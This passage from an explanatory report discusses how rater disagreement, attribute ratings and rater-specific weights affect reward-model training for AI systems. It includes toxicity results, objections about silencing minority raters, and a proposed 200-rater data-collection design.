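Conservative and Black raters also gave higher scores for emotional awareness than liberal and white raters did. If they rated more answers as emotionally aware, the models may have had less contrast to learn from. Or they may have valued a kind of awareness that the AI scorer did not recognize. The AI scorer's lower scores therefore don't show that these groups' feedback was worse.

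The handling of disagreement made a larger difference. Every method reduced toxicity compared with the original models:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that developers should preserve. The amount of training data may partly explain their results. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so requiring full agreement would leave about 260 to train on.

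Comparing averaging with using the first rater is more informative, since both should leave one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by over 50% more than using the first rater did, as expected if averaging removes noise. It also did almost as well as keeping every rating separate, even though it erases who disagreed with whom. Both of these approaches trained a single model for everyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether people benefit when a model preserves their own priorities. It does suggest that a majority vote discards information that an average keeps, such as how strongly raters felt.

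### Three objections

Critics can object that "correcting" perceptions could silence a minority that notices something real. The risk is serious because the model in effect treats some perceptions as wrong. Suppose one rater in five recognizes a coded insult. A φ trained on everyone's ratings would score the comment as mostly harmless, and the developer might label that rater unreliable.

The developer can reduce the risk by overriding a rater only when outside evidence settles the question. When a group repeatedly disagrees with the others on one kind of item, someone should read those items before changing any weights. The developer can also explain the insult to the other raters and ask them to rate the item again. If they change their ratings, the minority was right, and φ should reflect what the minority perceived. People from the groups concerned should help write the reference items,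 or the test will repeat the majority's oversights.

For some attributes, such as whether a joke is funny, no evidence could show which rater is right. The model should treat disagreement about these attributes as a difference in taste and predict each rater's own rating instead of using the shared estimate.

Another objection is that any list of attributes leaves things out. Movva and colleagues' features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over chance, so they missed much of what people respond to. An attribute's weight can also reflect something other than what the attribute's name suggests. Community Alignment raters strongly disfavored answers that mentioned sustainability, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts, not because they opposed it.

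A developer can add a shared remainder, g(x, y), learned directly from choices:

r_j(x, y) = w_j·φ(x, y) + g(x, y)

The remainder would improve predictions, but it could bring back the errors that φ was meant to remove, such as a preference for confident falsehoods. The developer should keep it small and check which answers it favors. Raters can also help extend the list. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which features of an example they like, as well as which example they prefer.

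The last objection is that attribute ratings, repeats and reference items all take raters' time. Cao and colleagues' reweighting worked with a few hundred labels per dataset, which suggests that estimating priorities takes few labels once good attribute judgments exist, at least for AI judges. Attribute ratings also train a φ that everyone shares, so a developer doesn't need them from every rater on every item. Correcting a shared error benefits every user, while personal weights may bring only small gains.

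### A minimal collection design

Suppose a developer can recruit 200 raters for 140 judgments each. One reasonable way to divide the work is:

| Part | Per rater | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 70 | 14,000 | Estimate priorities |
| Repeats at least a week later | 10 | 2,000 | Measure occasion noise |
| Reference items, half with a known error | 20 | 4,000 | Measure sensitivity and threshold |
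| Ratings of four attributes on ten of the comparisons | 40 | 8,000 | Train φ and separate perception from priorities |

Each rater needs a random ID that links their answers without revealing their name. If four people judge each ordinary pair, the 14,000 comparisons cover 3,500 pairs, and the overlap allows raters to be compared. Some raters should answer the attribute questions before making the overall choice and others after, because whichever comes first may influence the other.

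There is enough data to draw conclusions about the whole pool, but not about every rater. The developer could use the 2,000 repeats to estimate, to within two or three percentage points, how often people change their answers. But with only ten reference items of each kind, one rater's d′ would have a standard error of about 0.7, so the developer should shrink it toward the average as well.

With less money, the developer could collect attribute ratings from only some of the raters. Any version should include the identity codes, since they cost almost nothing and nobody can reconstruct them afterward.
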